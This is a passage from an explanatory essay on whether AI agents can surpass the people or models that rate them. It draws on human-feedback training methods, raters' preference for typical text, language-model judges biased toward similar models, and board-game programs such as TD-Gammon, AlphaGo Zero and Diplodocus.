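where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Positive feedback makes the action more likely in that situation, and negative feedback makes it less likely. Suppose the trainer now raises her standards and subtracts some amount $v$ from every mark she gives in state $s$. Averaged over the actions the agent might take, the effect on $\theta$ is

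$$-\alpha v\sum_a\pi(s,a)\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}=-\alpha v\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi(s,a)=0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The agent can therefore put up with a yardstick that moves, as long as it moves equally for all actions. An older method called TAMER cannot, because it treats each mark as a lasting estimate of how good the action is. When a trainer stops praising something the agent has mastered, TAMER takes this as news that the action has become worse, and the agent may unlearn it. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds.

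In the Go position, a rater of this kind would give B +10 points while the program still plays K. Once the program has switched to B, she would give K −10. This way of scoring doesn't limit the program to her own level, as long as she can see that B is better.

G is harder. COACH is only certain to improve the policy if the feedback reflects how well the *learner* would do after the action. The dog experiment shows that people remember what the learner used to do, but not that they can forecast how it will follow up a move they don't understand. Dandekar and colleagues' driving study comes closer to testing that ability, and it found a small effect.

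### What it costs to be unusual

Psychologists have measured how much weight people give to opinions that differ from their own. In a typical experiment, someone makes an estimate, sees another person's estimate and then gives a final answer. If she first dates an event to 1800, sees 1850 and settles on 1815, she has moved 15 of the 50 years, so the advice had a weight of 0.3. In *Receiving other people's advice* (2004), Ilan Yaniv found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their first opinion, and that people who knew more about the subject discounted it more heavily. Some discounting is sensible, because an estimate far from a well-informed person's is often wrong. But Yaniv's participants would have been more accurate if they had used the advice better.

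Grant review is closer to rating actions than estimating dates is, because experts there score plans that somebody else came up with. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, which produced 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Highly novel proposals got lower scores. So did proposals close to the evaluator's own field, which we wouldn't expect if experts simply favoured work like their own. They may see more flaws in work they know well. The study compared scores, not research results, so we can't tell from it how many of the novel proposals deserved better.

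For chatbots there is evidence from the ratings that developers actually train on. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked whether raters prefer text that is typical, meaning text to which a language model gives a high probability before any training on ratings. They write the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y)=u(x,y)+\alpha\log p_0(y\mid x)+\text{noise},$$

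where $u$ is the real usefulness of the response and $p_0$ is the probability that the untuned model gives it. If $\alpha$ is above zero, raters pay a premium for typical text.

The estimate of $\alpha$ comes from a public dataset in which people had rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The dataset yielded 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal marks for correctness. The more typical response in a pair tended to get the higher mark for helpfulness, with $\alpha$ at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which model measured typicality. A response one standard deviation more typical than its rival would win about 59% of the time.

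Usefulness depends on more than correctness, though. If typical phrasing is easier to read, some of the premium is deserved. Four other datasets gave a weaker test, because most of them had no separate marks for correctness. In these, raters preferred the more typical response in 54% to 62% of pairs. One of the four contained judgements by GPT-4, so the preference is not limited to human raters.

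Training can make a modest preference much stronger. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength $\beta$, that keeps the trained model close to the untuned one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues show that the best policy under both the reward and the penalty is

$$p(y\mid x)\propto p_0(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{u(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose two answers are equally useful, but the untuned model gives one three times as often as the other. If $\alpha=\beta$, the exponent is 2, and the trained model gives the more common answer nine times as often. As $\beta$ gets smaller, the rarer answer almost disappears.

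This handicaps unusual answers but does not cap them, since an unusual answer still gets the higher reward if it is better by more than the premium. The handicap matters most where answers are about equally good, as with jokes. When the researchers asked a model five times for a joke about cars, it gave the same one about a fork in the road each time. The model could still produce other jokes, and asking for several along with their probabilities led to much more variety. In creative writing, this kind of prompt made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

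However, a repetitive model does not prove that its raters were biased. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained on example answers can be less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data. It also notes that the typicality premium would remain even with a perfectly accurate reward model, because the premium is in the preferences themselves. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not remove it.

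### A teammate nobody could read

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give each other hints, within strict limits, and try to build five piles in order for a maximum of 25 points. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had 29 people play three games with each of two programs, without telling them which was which. SmartBot follows human-written rules. Other-Play learned the game by reinforcement learning, with a method designed to make it cooperate with strangers. In earlier tests with copies of itself, SmartBot had averaged 23.0 points and Other-Play 24.1.

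Scores with human partners did not differ significantly between SmartBot and Other-Play ($p=0.709$), but people trusted SmartBot more, felt they understood it better, thought it was the better player and preferred to play with it. The 19 most experienced players rated Other-Play lower than the ten novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same.

Some players did far better with the program they disliked. Three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot, yet one of them scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, another 57 and 28, and the third 68 and 48. Among the five people with the largest gaps in either direction, four had scored higher with Other-Play. The sample is small and the decks were shuffled, so luck accounts for some of the gaps. Still, training an agent on these players' preferences would have pushed it away from the play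 that earned them the most points.

The players had reasons for their dislike. One complained about Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". The training method assumes a partner who has trained in the same way, and some versions of the program use a hint about colour to mean that the partner should discard the fifth card, which no human newcomer would guess. Such a hint resembles G in the Go position, which is strong only if whoever plays next knows how to follow it up. In a cooperative game the human plays next, so a low mark may be right.

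The players' ratings of how well the team was playing rose slightly with the score (a correlation of about 0.28), but their ratings of how well the *agent* was playing had no significant correlation with it. Players could tell to some extent that a game had gone well, but not whether the agent's choices were the reason.

### AI judges and their own answers

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, which raises the same question about the judge's own plan. If a judge knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and marks each response by whether it matches the judge's own answer, it would give a copy of itself 100% and a candidate that got everything right only 70%. This is the match score again, and it would strictly cap candidates at the judge's level.

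Real judges lean in this direction. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. They also measured how similar each candidate was to each judge. Counting how often two models agree would not be enough, because accurate models agree a lot simply by being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The researchers therefore measured

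$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the agreement they observed and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what they would expect from unrelated models of the same accuracy. Their version also takes account of how confident the models are and whether they make the *same* mistake.

Candidates more similar to the judge got higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this is fair, because more accurate candidates also tend to resemble a good judge. But with accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

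Using a judge from another company may not help much. Goel and colleagues found that different models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

A correlation with similarity could arise because judges pass wrong answers they share or because they fail right answers they don't share. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) gets closer to the cause by separating the questions a judge can answer from those it can't. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, and the researchers added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning. Human experts marked 1,200 answers from six models. Five of the models then judged pairs of answers, picking the correct one with no reference answer, with a reference they had written themselves, or with one written by an expert. The table gives their agreement with the human experts, on a scale where 1 is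 perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own answer | Could answer: expert's answer | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own answer | Could not answer: expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
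| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

A judge that writes out its own answer first comes about as close as it can to rating against its own plan. This helped every judge on questions it could answer but none on questions it couldn't, where GPT-4o's agreement with the experts fell by almost half. When the judges marked single answers as right or wrong, the effect on questions they couldn't answer was mixed, so the harm is less certain than the benefit.

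Without a reference answer, four of the five judges still did somewhat better than chance on questions they had failed to answer correctly, so they could sometimes recognise a correct answer that they had not produced. But the margin was small, and these models are from 2024. Newer models can answer many more questions, which moves the problem to harder questions but does not obviously remove it.

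Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges expert solutions that people had edited to make them wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' agreement with the experts was 0.69 with the correct solution, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the edited one, which led them to fail many correct answers. Agreement was 0.50 with a solution to an unrelated question, close to the level with none, so the judges were evidently comparing answers with the reference and marking down the differences. Occasionally a judge identified the reference as wrong and overruled it. The experiment is the clearest evidence that a mistaken plan can *cause* a rater to mark down better work, although the raters were machines and the researchers had told them to use the plan.

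AI judges may behave differently on open-ended work. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a finding that AI reviewers of scientific papers focus on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do. A judge like that would not penalize an idea for being new, but would give it little credit for novelty.

### Ideas that looked better than they were

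Si and colleagues found experts who were too generous to unfamiliar ideas, whereas the evidence so far might suggest that raters are too hard on them. In 2024 they ran a large blind study in which researchers rated project ideas from human experts and an AI system. The system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed the duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The raters judged the AI's ideas more novel than the human ones.

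For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas assigned to them at random, without letting them choose between human and AI ideas. Reviewers scored the finished projects, and the scores of the AI's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the changes:

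| Measure | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before testing, the AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on expected effectiveness, by 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards they scored lower, by 4.13 to 4.78, although this reversal was not statistically significant. Si and colleagues checked whether the researchers who carried out the ideas had altered them, and concluded that this did not explain the gap. Reviewers often have to speculate about whether an untested idea will work, but when a project is finished they can look at the experiments, and they also hold it to a higher standard of rigour.

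This result is hard to reconcile with the grant competition, where novelty lowered the scores. The two studies measured different things, since Si and colleagues asked reviewers how novel an idea *seemed* to them. Reviewers may also be more open to new ideas when no grant money depends on their answer. Whatever the reason, we can't assume that a rater who doesn't understand an action will mark it down.

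An agent trained on the first round of scores would have learned to produce more ideas of this kind, just as the Go program trained on the signed value score learned to play the bad move that the amateur overrated. Si and colleagues suggest feeding the experimental results back into the search for ideas, or training a model to predict those results, since testing each idea takes a researcher's time.

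## Board games: learning from expert moves and from results

Moves in a board game are much quicker to test than research ideas. A computer can play thousands of games, and nobody disputes who won. Researchers have therefore been able to train one program on expert moves and another on game results, then compare how well the two play.

Most of these experiments involve copying moves. Nobody rated the programs' actions by how good they were. Copying an expert amounts to training on the match score, so we can learn a lot from the games about that score but very little about raters who can give extra credit for a better move.

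### Backgammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers along a track of 24 points. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, compares two neural networks he built to play it. One of them, Neurogammon, learned from a database of expert games. Its input was the number of checkers on each point, plus some hand-made features that captured important expert concepts. It reached a strong intermediate level and won the 1989 International Computer Olympiad.

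TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself. It estimates the result to expect from each position it could move to, and picks the best one. After every move it adjusts its weights $w$ by

$$\Delta w=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k,$$

where $Y_t$ is its estimate at step $t$ and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. If the next estimate is higher than the current one, the current one was probably too low, so the network raises it. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the correction reaches back to earlier positions. At the end of the game the actual result takes the place of $Y_{t+1}$, which ties the whole chain of estimates to who won.

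TD-Gammon began by playing at random, and its first games could last thousands of moves. Given only the raw board, it matched Neurogammon after 200,000 games, although Neurogammon also had the expert features. When Tesauro gave TD-Gammon the same features, it played far better than Neurogammon and every other program. This second comparison is fairer because both networks had the same information about the board. But TD-Gammon could generate as many games as it needed, while the supply of expert games was limited, so some of its lead may come from more practice.

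TD-Gammon's first version lost 13 points over 51 games against some of the world's best players. The second lost 7 points over 38 games, and version 2.1 lost 1 point over 40. These are small samples for a game with dice, but former world champion Bill Robertie also judged that the program had come very close to the best humans.

Experts then changed how they played. For about 30 years, nearly all had answered an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which puts a lone checker on a valuable point at the risk of losing it. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon played out the alternatives many times, and slotting did worse than "splitting" the two checkers at the back. A few top players tried splitting in tournaments and did well, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared. A score for matching expert openings would have penalized splitting in 1990 and slotting in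 1995, though the rules of backgammon had not changed.

Another case is closer to rating because TD-Gammon was used to judge a human expert's move. In the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon's analysis put a different play ahead by nearly a tenth of a point, one that Tesauro says players would traditionally reject. But this estimate came from games in which TD-Gammon played both sides, so strictly it shows which play is better if TD-Gammon carries on afterwards. Human players' tournament results support the split, while Tesauro reports nothing similar for the 4-4 play.

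TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, and choosing well in backgammon often depends on smaller differences than that. Tesauro explains that the program still chose good moves because the positions a player can reach in one move are similar, so its estimates for them are off by about the same amount. An error that is the same for every option cancels when we compare them, just as the rater's plan cancels in the signed value score. The worst-case loss of $2e/(1-\gamma)$ arises only when the errors differ between options. A rater who scores every option too low can therefore still teach an agent well if she ranks the options correctly.

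Tesauro also thought the dice helped by forcing the program into positions it would not have chosen. Without them, a program that plays only itself might reach only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that looks fine because its opponent has the same weaknesses. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go.

### Go: predicting professionals and beating them

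A Go program can become strong by copying expert moves. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a network on professional games until it predicted the expert's move in 55% of positions, about as accurately as a 6-dan human player. The network did not look ahead, yet it won 97% of its games against GnuGo, a traditional program that searches possible continuations.

AlphaGo started from human games too. Its policy network first learned to predict expert moves, then improved by playing against itself. Silver (2016) says this second stage adjusted the policy towards winning games, "rather than maximizing predictive accuracy". A separate value network learned to predict who would win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo searched ahead, using the policy network to suggest moves and the value network to help judge the resulting positions.

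In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played an unusual move, now known as move 37, that commentators took for a mistake. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game.

A network that learns to predict human moves receives a penalty of $-\log p$ for each one, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the move the human played. To keep this penalty low, it has to give a move like 37 a very small probability. If we use the same formula to score an agent's moves against human habits, move 37 receives a penalty of 9.2, while a move that half of all players would choose receives 0.7.

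A rater using the same method would also have marked Lee down for move 78 in the fourth game, which he won. According to Google, that move also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played.

AlphaGo Zero learned without the human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started it from random play and had it play 4.9 million games against itself over three days. For comparison, they trained a network with the same architecture to predict human moves in amateur games from an online server.

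The human-trained network predicted 54.3% of moves in a separate set of professional games, against 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within 24 hours of training, and after 72 hours it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. Scoring the two players by how often they matched the professionals' moves would have ranked the weaker one higher.

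The difference between the two networks is only about five moves in a hundred, so most of what AlphaGo Zero does would not look strange to a professional. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences before it began to play new variations more often. A larger version that trained for 40 days became much stronger and also matched professionals slightly more often, at 51.3%, so play can improve without becoming less human. A single disagreement can decide a game, though, and these percentages don't measure how much each one mattered.

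Silver and colleagues are less clear about which network better predicts the winners of professional games. They write that the human-trained network did, but in their table it has the larger error, 0.207 against 0.177 for AlphaGo Zero.

"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" warns that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained to copy it. A system that starts from such data can still pass human level if it goes on to learn from results, as AlphaGo Master did. Master used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, along with human games and hand-made features, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. Human data may have held Master back a little, but the match does not isolate the cause because the two programs also used different features.

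### When copying does not set a ceiling

AlphaGo Zero also learns by copying, but it copies the choices of its own search. In each position the search tries moves with a high value of

$$Q(s,a)+U(s,a),\qquad U(s,a)\propto\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average result the search has estimated for the move so far, $P$ is the probability the network gives it, and $N$ is how often the search has tried it. At first, the search rarely tries a move with a small $P$. If the move turns out well when tried, $Q$ rises and the search tries it more often. A program can therefore end up playing a move to which its network gave a low probability.

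The network then trains to make

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a m_a\log p_a$$

as small as possible (leaving out a term that keeps the weights small). The first part compares $v$, its prediction of the result, with the actual result $z$. In the second part, $m_a$ is the probability of playing move $a$ that came out of the search, and $p_a$ is the network's own probability for it. This second part is a match score.

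It sets no fixed ceiling because the search usually plays much better than the network does alone. The 40-day version had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. Elo measures playing strength, and a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time. Once the network has learned to copy the search, the next search starts from a better network and finds better moves. This is the policy iteration loop from the Go example, and real game results correct the value estimates in each round.

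A match score therefore keeps an agent near the level of whoever supplies the plan. That is roughly human level when the plan is human, but the score can also be calculated against a plan that is not human or that changes over time.

### Chess: the engine's move or the engine's scores

An expert can supply evaluations as well as moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) varied what a learner got from the same expert, Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess engines. They took positions from human games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each.

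They then trained three small networks, each with about 9 million parameters. The first learned to predict the score of each move, the second learned to score positions, and the third, the copier, learned to predict only Stockfish's top move. In play, the first two picked the move with the best predicted result, without searching further ahead. The Elo figures are their leads over the copier.

| What the network learned | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's best move found | Elo lead, same games | Elo lead, same number of labels |
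|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| Score of each position | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

A lead of 492 rating points means winning roughly 94% of the points in a match. Part of this lead comes from having more labels to learn from, because an average position has about 29 legal moves, each with a score, but only one best move. When each network learned from 40 million labels (last column), the lead of the network that learned move scores fell to 252 rating points, or about 81% of the points in a match.

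Even that comparison favored the copier, because Stockfish had to score every legal move in a position to label the best one. Each of the copier's labels therefore took about 29 times as much engine time as a single move score.

Ruoss and colleagues' main hypothesis is that the copier does worse because its training leaves out all information about the other moves. They suspect that learning Stockfish's preferences over all the moves would close most of the gap, but they did not test this. The copier found the best move almost as often as the others, at 57% against 63% for the network that learned move scores. When the network that learned scores misses the best move, it can still pick one that is nearly as good, whereas the copier's training gives it no way to distinguish a small mistake from a disastrous one.

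This shows that a network can learn more from scores than from moves, but it can't show that a learner can surpass its teacher. Stockfish's best move is by definition the one it scores highest, so a perfect learner would play the same chess from either kind of label. In the Go example, this would mean that K and B were the same move. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, was rated 2,299 in a tournament where the Stockfish that labelled its data was rated 2,711. Ruoss and colleagues write that such training is "unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle".

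However, the teacher's quality did not limit the small networks. When Stockfish spent ten times as long on each label, a small network's puzzle accuracy went from 84.0% to 83.3%. A learner's performance can be capped by how much it is able to learn, and in that case a better rater would not raise the cap.

Ruoss and colleagues also tested AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learned chess by playing itself, without its search. It scored 1,777 when it played the move its policy network ranked highest and 1,992 when it played the move with the best predicted result. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same ideas, scored 2,292 with the first method and 2,418 with the second. Choosing by predicted result took far more computing, because the program had to evaluate the position after every legal move.

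Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained language models in a similar way in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, rewarding each chess move using scores from a network already trained on chess. These graded rewards often worked better than a reward that only marked a move right or wrong. All the models still stopped improving far below expert level. Hwang and colleagues attribute this mainly to how little chess the models knew before this training. Like the result with Stockfish's extra time, this suggests a limit in the learner.

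The 270-million-parameter network raises a different problem, which is that how good a move is can depend on the opponent. Its Lichess rating was 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Possible explanations include that people resign lost games while programs don't, and that ratings in the two groups may not be comparable. But chess masters who studied its games also found an aggressive style that works better on people. In one game it sacrificed a piece, which was a mistake against perfect play according to Stockfish, but the sacrifice worked because the human opponent missed the narrow path to an advantage and blundered six moves later.

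### Diplomacy: when other players expect human moves

In chess or Go, this dependence does little harm. One player's gain is the other's loss, so a strategy that does well against the best possible opponent does at least as well against anyone else. A program can train against itself without knowing how people play.

Diplomacy, by contrast, has seven players, who compete for control of a map of Europe. They write their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. An army rarely gets far without support from another army, often another player's. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

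Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained Diplomacy agents by self-play with no human data. In a two-player variant, their agent was superhuman. In the full game, the agent's way of playing was incompatible with that of agents whose training had started from human games, and it did badly among them. The researchers took this as strong evidence that Diplomacy has several stable ways to play, each of which works well only if the other players share it.

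Suppose two players gain 10 points each if both follow the human convention, 12 each if both follow a convention that a program invented, and nothing if they differ. A program that trains with copies of itself may settle on its own convention and correctly learn that it is worth 12 points with those partners. If it then plays with people who follow the human convention 95% of the time and the program's convention the other 5%, its own convention is worth $0.05\times12=0.6$ points on average, and the human convention is worth $0.95\times10=9.5$.

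An action's value depends on who acts afterwards, including partners, so the policy $\pi$ in $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ has to describe everyone whose later choices affect the result. The Hanabi players who disliked Other-Play faced the same problem as humans partnered with an AI agent.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed a remedy called piKL. They first train a network to imitate people, which gives a human policy $\pi_{\text{human}}$. The agent then looks for the policy that maximises

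$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{human}}\right),$$

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the agent's probabilities are from the human ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of that distance. If the values $Q$ are fixed, the best policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{human}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

In Diplomacy the values also depend on what the other players do, so the algorithm works out everyone's policy together, over many rounds.

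The agent copies people when $\beta$ is very large and ignores them when it is very small. In between, it favors a rare move only if the move's advantage is big enough to outweigh its rarity. Suppose people play one move 90% of the time and another 10%, but the rarer move is better by 0.1. With $\beta=0.1$, the agent plays the common move 77% of the time. With $\beta=0.02$, it plays the rarer, better move 94% of the time.

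The penalty handicaps unusual moves, much as the raters' preference for typical text handicaps unusual text, but an agent can overcome it. Suppose people would play a move like AlphaGo's with probability 1 in 10,000 and a rival move half the time. The agent becomes more likely to choose the unusual move once that move's advantage over the rival exceeds $\beta\ln 5000$, or about $8.5\beta$. At $\beta=0.01$, this threshold is 8.5 percentage points in the chance of winning, so the agent would favor an unusual move that is ten points better than the rival, but not one that is five points better.

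Jacob, Wu and colleagues found that in chess and Go, search with this penalty predicted strong players' moves better than imitation alone and played better. In no-press Diplomacy, it predicted human moves as well as imitation did and played much better.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues then built the penalty into self-play in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). Their method draws $\beta$ from a range of values, because some people play closer to the usual human moves than others. This gives the agent a model of how people of different strengths play, and it learns to respond well to that model. They entered two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Both had a higher average score than every other participant who played more than two games, and they ranked first and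 third by Elo.

Diplodocus got better by staying close to human play, which AlphaGo Zero did not need to do. But Diplodocus also learned from results, and it used human games as evidence of what the other players would do. Predicting how other players will act is a better reason to penalise unfamiliar actions than the belief that experts know best. This reason applies to any agent whose success depends on people understanding and responding to its actions, and it gets weaker as those people learn what to expect.

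### People who study the machines

Backgammon players learned from TD-Gammon within a few years, and Go players later learned from superhuman programs too. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances compared with the program's own choice. The quality of human moves rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also more often made moves that nobody had played before, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

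A Go program judged the moves, so a player who memorises programs' moves can score well without understanding them. The study also compares different periods, and other changes in professional Go over those years may have affected the results. Still, a rater who has only memorised a move will no longer mark it as a blunder.

An experiment can separate the effect of the machines from other changes. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues had 1,155 people play a game in which they made ten moves through a network, gaining or losing points with each move. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid losses, so its opening moves look like mistakes. In one example, always taking the largest immediate reward earned 1,600 points, while the best strategy earned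 2,650.

The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs that had trained on 1,000 networks. From the second generation on, people saw the average scores of players from the previous generation, chose one player to learn from, then watched and reproduced that player's moves.

People rarely found the strategy on their own. It never appeared in 14 of the 15 human-only groups, and in the other group one person discovered it and four more learned it. People learned it in all 15 groups that began with programs, and nine of those groups kept it through to the last generation, long after the programs had gone. When asked to write down their strategy, between 30% and 50% of people in these groups described accepting losses, which means many of them understood what they were doing.

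The advantage shrank over time. People in the groups that began with programs earned about 405 points more than the others in the first generation that learned from the programs, and about 229 more in the last.

Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's strategy spreads if people would be unlikely to find it themselves, can learn it and pass it on, and can see that it works. People can't learn and pass on some discoveries. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, far outperforms people, but Brinkmann and colleagues note that it has not yet given them new intuitions about how proteins fold. A rater could trust such a program's record and still be unable to judge a particular prediction.

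Seeing that a strategy works also mattered a great deal. In the first generation that could learn from others, 90% of people in the mixed groups chose to learn from a program, based on its average score. When Brinkmann and colleagues simulated learners who instead chose which player to learn from at random, adding machines no longer helped the best strategy survive if it was hard to discover.

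## How an agent can end up better than its rater

Most of the board-game programs overtook people by learning from who won. An agent can also overtake its rater when it learns only from her judgements. The policy improvement theorem shows that this is possible if her value estimates are accurate. If they aren't, whether the agent overtakes her depends on which of her mistakes it learns.

### Judging takes less skill than doing

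Like the sports coach, a rater can often judge what she couldn't do herself. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, built their training method on this difference. A person watches an agent and gives it positive or negative marks, and the agent learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the mark for taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then takes the action with the highest predicted mark:

$$a=\arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$$

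The agent doesn't add up marks over time, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered where an action leads. The agent therefore gains nothing by walking in circles to collect praise, as the reward-seeking virtual dogs did.

They tested the method on Tetris, in which the player stacks falling pieces and clears rows by filling them. The program described each placement by how it changed the board, such as the column heights and the number of covered holes. If the trainer marked down a placement that covered a hole, the program lowered the mark it predicted for covering holes on any board. A few marks could therefore influence its play in positions the trainer had never seen.

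Nine people trained the program, four of whom had no background in computer science. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, compare the results with those of programs that learned from the game's score:

| Method | Lines per game by game 3 | Peak lines per game | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
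| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned much faster than the others, but the genetic algorithm eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines. Knox and Stone thought TAMER's learning method was a more likely cause of that gap than the raters' limits, since some of the stronger programs used the same kind of formula to describe the board. They suspected that TAMER's small, constant-sized updates held it back, or that the formula was too simple to represent a trainer's marks.

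Most trainers stopped rating the program by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make it any better. The experiment can't show whether they had nothing more to teach it or it couldn't learn what they were still trying to teach. It also compares TAMER with other programs, not with the trainers' own play, so it is evidence that ratings work quickly but not that an agent can surpass its rater.

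The 2009 paper does identify one way a trainer's knowledge limits the agent. Normally, the trainer punishes a bad action until its predicted mark falls below another action's, and TAMER then tries the other one. This doesn't work for good actions the trainer doesn't know about. In the Go position, an amateur who praises K every time gives the program no reason to try G.

Adding the task's own reward can help with this. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, call human marks "rich yet flawed" and the task's reward "poor yet flawless". They tried eight ways of combining the two in Mountain Car, a task where a car starts in a valley and has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. The agent loses one point for every time step. For the human marks, they used two models of trainers' marks, one from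 a typical trainer and one from the best of 19.

The most effective combination chose the action that maximised

$$Q(s,a)+w\,\hat H(s,a),$$

where $Q$ is the value the agent has learned from the task's reward and $w$ is the weight on the human model. The weight shrank by 2% after every attempt, so it was down to 13% of its starting value after 100 attempts and almost nothing after 500. Over the last 100 of 500 attempts, this combination and several others did better than either the human model or the reward-based learner alone. Most of them still came out ahead when the reward-based learner had 1,000 attempts. Knox and Stone reported each combination at the best of several settings, which flatters the combinations a little.

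In this arrangement, the trainer's judgement shapes the agent's initial behaviour, which training on the task's reward then changes. This requires a task whose reward somebody can compute, but ratings were supposed to replace such rewards.

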